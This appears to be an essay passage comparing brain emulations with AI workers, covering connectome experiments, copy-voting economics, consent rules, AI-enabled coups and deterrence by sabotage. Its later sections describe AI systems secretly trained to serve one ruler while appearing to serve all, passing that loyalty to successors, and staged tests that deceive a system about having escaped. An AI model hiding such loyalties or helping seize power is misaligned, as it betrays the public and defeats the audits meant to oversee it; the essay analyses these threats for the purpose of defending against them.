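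Researchers at the University of Washington showed by experiment that a walking body is poor evidence of an emulated brain, as critics argue. In *The digital sphinx*, they attached the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and trained the software connecting them until the fly walked. One reviewer wanted them to try a random network as well. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have contributed something useful, but neither comment changes the conclusion.

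Shuffling the connections is a better test. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 simplified neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas with obstacles. When they shuffled which neurons connect to which, but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached only 18%.

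This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring itself finds the food. In November, *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt what appears to be the same experiment and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly. The network supplied only one number to that rule, a measure of how attractive the odour was. Shuffling the connections spoils that number, so the fly gets lost even though the network never computed a route.

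Muñoz Arias also ran two fly connectomes, one female and one male, in bodies of his own design. The wiring made the fly extend its proboscis towards sugar and resist when something pushed its leg. Its six legs never coordinated, so it tipped over. It also couldn't stay stable in flight without an engineered controller.

### What the wiring leaves out

Some of these failures show what a connectome lacks. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump passes on its signal partly through an electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't record. In Minnick and colleagues' model, the signal stopped there until they added a connection by hand.

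The model's sense of smell had a different fault, with about 68% of the neurons in its memory centre responding to any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To correct this, Minnick and colleagues had to weaken the output of one class of neurons to 15% of the strength implied by the synapse counts. The software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases had also misclassified a neuron that normally reduces activity in the memory centre, so in the model it increased it.

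They could spot these errors because biologists have studied flies for decades and know roughly what a correct result looks like, but nobody knows what activity to expect from the cells that store one lawyer's knowledge of merger law.

An employer would also need much more than a generic human brain. One fly's connectome is useful for studying other flies because their brains are so similar, and Eon's fly combines data from several animals, according to The Verge. But a law firm would need what makes the lawyer different from other people, including her training and her memory of past cases, because a model could behave like a healthy human without knowing any law.

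### AI arrived first

Hanson's economics assumed that emulations would come before other software could do most human jobs. Participants at a 2011 workshop put the probability at 85% that emulation would come after brain-inspired AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person. The AI workers of 2026 differ from both, because they learned their skills mainly from text and practice, and their developers didn't need to scan a brain.

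Emulations would therefore probably enter an economy that already has copyable AI workers. In the earlier example, the most willing emulated lawyer can't charge less than 10 dollars an hour, 2 of which she needs to live on. An AI lawyer has no living expenses, so if its other costs are the same, its owner can charge 8 dollars. Firms would then hire emulations only for work that AI does badly or for clients who want a particular person.

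The first group to run emulations would also have a smaller advantage if its rivals already had millions of AI engineers. But data centres built for AI could run emulations too, so the overhang might be very large.

Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine one way emulation could still arrive first. In their story, AI causes several catastrophes in the 2030s, governments ban larger models, and a company emulates a human brain around 2080. They also point out that AI could speed up emulation research. Software already does much of the tracing of neurons through microscope images.

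A recent argument against emulation research is based on the older worry that AI developers would use its results. According to this argument, the research does more harm than good, even if a complete emulation would be safer than other AI. Researchers would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they could emulate the whole, so a project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would make AI more dangerous without producing an emulation.

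Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse, because an algorithm that works is easier to find than the one a human brain uses. The result might seem human for half a minute and then drift from human behaviour as it learned in its own way.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, argued in 2023 that mapping connections is an exception because it helps emulation more than AI. Another reply is that a closed project could keep its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation. But the secrecy would have to last for decades, and the project would need many of the few hundred people who know the field.

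The most convincing reply is that emulation research can't reveal much if AI developers have already found the dangerous methods. AI's progress without brain scans has made that more plausible than it was in 2011, but that progress also makes emulation less likely to arrive in time to help.

### Votes, copies and consent

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked how humans could live alongside emulations and any AI with interests of its own. They argued that such minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, because they could cost little to run, think fast, copy themselves or feel pleasure more intensely. A government that always gave resources to those who would benefit most might leave humans with nothing.

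They considered a compromise in which digital minds would get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. If the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the human share would equal today's entire economy, and the digital minds would give up almost nothing. But humans would have to rely on minds that own nearly everything to keep their promise, and Sudland's promises to Norland failed because of the same problem.

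In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman turned to rights and institutions. If people can copy themselves without limit, a country can't also promise every copy a vote and an income. If running a copy costs 5 dollars an hour, a clan of slightly more than 50 million copies could outvote 50 million humans in a one-hour election for about 250 million dollars.

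A law could make new copies wait a year before they vote. Running them for that year would cost 2.2 trillion dollars at human speed, but only about 22 billion at a hundredth of that speed. The law would therefore have to measure the year by the copy's own experience.

Giving each clan a single vote would stop this kind of fraud more simply. But a clan might alter some copies until a court accepted them as new people, or a party might scan thousands of humans who all vote the same way. Neither rule would restrain a ruler who took power with an army of copies instead of winning an election.

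Limits on reproduction could restrain an army too. If anyone making a copy first had to set aside ten years of the copy's running costs, about $438,000 at $5 an hour, a law firm that wanted a thousand lawyers for one day would have to set aside $438 million. The firm might instead run the copies abroad, or repeatedly restart one registered lawyer and insist that she is the same person. A government could exempt its own soldiers, so the limit would restrain private clans more than the group most likely to want copied soldiers.

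Bostrom and Shulman propose a safeguard against servitude: a digital mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They recognise this may not be enough, because someone could engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant person could copy herself into a vast exploited class. An owner could also formally satisfy the rule by resetting a worker until she agrees. A right to withdraw her consent and move to another host would protect her better, unless one group owns all the hosts.

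Enforcing laws against the abuse of emulations requires inspectors who can look inside private computers. The same power would let a government find and copy any emulation in the country, so protecting emulations from private owners could put them under state control. A country could require a court and a separate agency to approve each inspection, though a ruler who controlled both could still abuse the power.

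Bostrom and Shulman also suggest storing the states of AI systems, so that a later society could restore or compensate those that people had wronged. This might help an emulation whose owner deleted her, but it would do little for one still at work. An owner could also avoid storing an emulation's state by never reporting that she existed.

### Loyalty that a developer can train

AI systems that aren't emulations could pose the same danger as loyal copies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need many soldiers and officials to cooperate.

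A head of state might replace them with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer might train a system to serve him secretly while appearing to serve everybody, and that system might pass the loyalty on to the successor it helps build. Or the leaders of an AI project might keep its best systems to themselves and use thousands of copies to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers before anyone else has comparable systems.

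In Shulman's scenario, a ruler has to find a loyal officer before he can copy her. An AI developer can train loyalty into a system, which should be much easier than finding the right person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want independent experts to check these systems for hidden loyalties, several institutions to have access to the most capable ones, and armed forces to avoid relying on a single AI system.

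Variety helps only if the systems are really different. Suppose an army buys from five suppliers, and each system has a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty to the same plotter. If these chances are independent, the plotter has less than a 1% chance of controlling at least three of the five. If all five suppliers built their systems on the same company's model, that chance could be close to 10%. A president could also invent an emergency and use it to order the army to switch off the safeguards.

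AI workers lack some of the safeguards against a ruler's abuse of power that emulations would have. An emulated officer would inherit human motives, and she might refuse to fire on a crowd because she remembers her sister marching in one. An AI soldier might also refuse if its developers trained it to, but they could train the next version to obey. A ruler can't easily remove the officer's conscience without damaging the rest of her mind. Human motives also have disadvantages, since an officer can be greedy or want revenge.

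An emulated lawyer could claim to be the person who signed a contract, owned a house and raised a son. The son could go to court for her even if her owner had cut her off from the outside world. An AI worker has no earlier life as a person, so its claim to rights would depend on what it is now. Experts disagree about whether such systems feel anything.

People who know the original can also help test an emulation. A colleague of twenty years might notice that the emulation had become oddly obedient, and could ask about a case that only the two of them remember. An AI has no original, so although its developers can run millions of tests on it, they can't ask an old friend whether its answers seem out of character.

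### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

A bid for power with AI could provoke a preventive attack, just as one with emulations could. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace by discouraging states from making the attempt.

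They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they advise governments to state clearly what they would attack and how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Governments have dealt with vague red lines before, including in the Cold War, but a nuclear attack would at least have been unmistakable once it happened.

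Another problem is that an attack could provoke retaliation. If Norland is three months behind and its sabotage sets Sudland back six months, Norland ends up three months ahead, and Sudland has the same reason to attack that Norland had. This could go on until one of them starts bombing or, as supporters of the proposal might hope, until both agree to slow down together.

An emulation project would be easiest to sabotage while it still depends on its scanning facility. But as long as the field has fewer than 500 specialists, a rival might delay the project more by hiring 50 of them than by attacking the facility.

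### Controlling a mind and treating it well

Keeping AI workers loyal may be cruel if they have interests of their own. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with Emma, the emulation in their story. A company builds her by averaging brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her for the equivalent of millions of years until she can think coherently. For part of that time, her mind works like a dreaming or psychotic person's.

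The company then tests her values by tricking her into thinking she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory so she can't form a plan against it.

Bradley and Saad argue that if an AI merits moral consideration, making it safe in this way is likely to wrong it deeply, through deception, suffering and destruction. They hold that an AI merits such consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests. They apply the argument to the likely successors of today's language models as well as to emulations. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but they conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have solved these problems.

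Emma is not strictly an emulation, because she is not a copy of a particular person. She has no family to speak up for her and no old friend to notice what the company has done to her. In these respects, she is more like an AI worker than like the emulated lawyer.

Audits for hidden loyalties create the same conflict. To find out whether a system would join a coup, auditors may have to stage one and make the system believe it is real. If they refuse to deceive it, a disloyal system may end up in charge of an army. Tools that read a system's motives from its software would avoid some of the deception, but auditors can't yet rely on them.

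An emulated officer could at least agree to staged tests before anyone copied her, as soldiers accept drills when they enlist. An AI can't agree to anything before it exists, and if it agrees afterwards, that may be because its developers trained it to.
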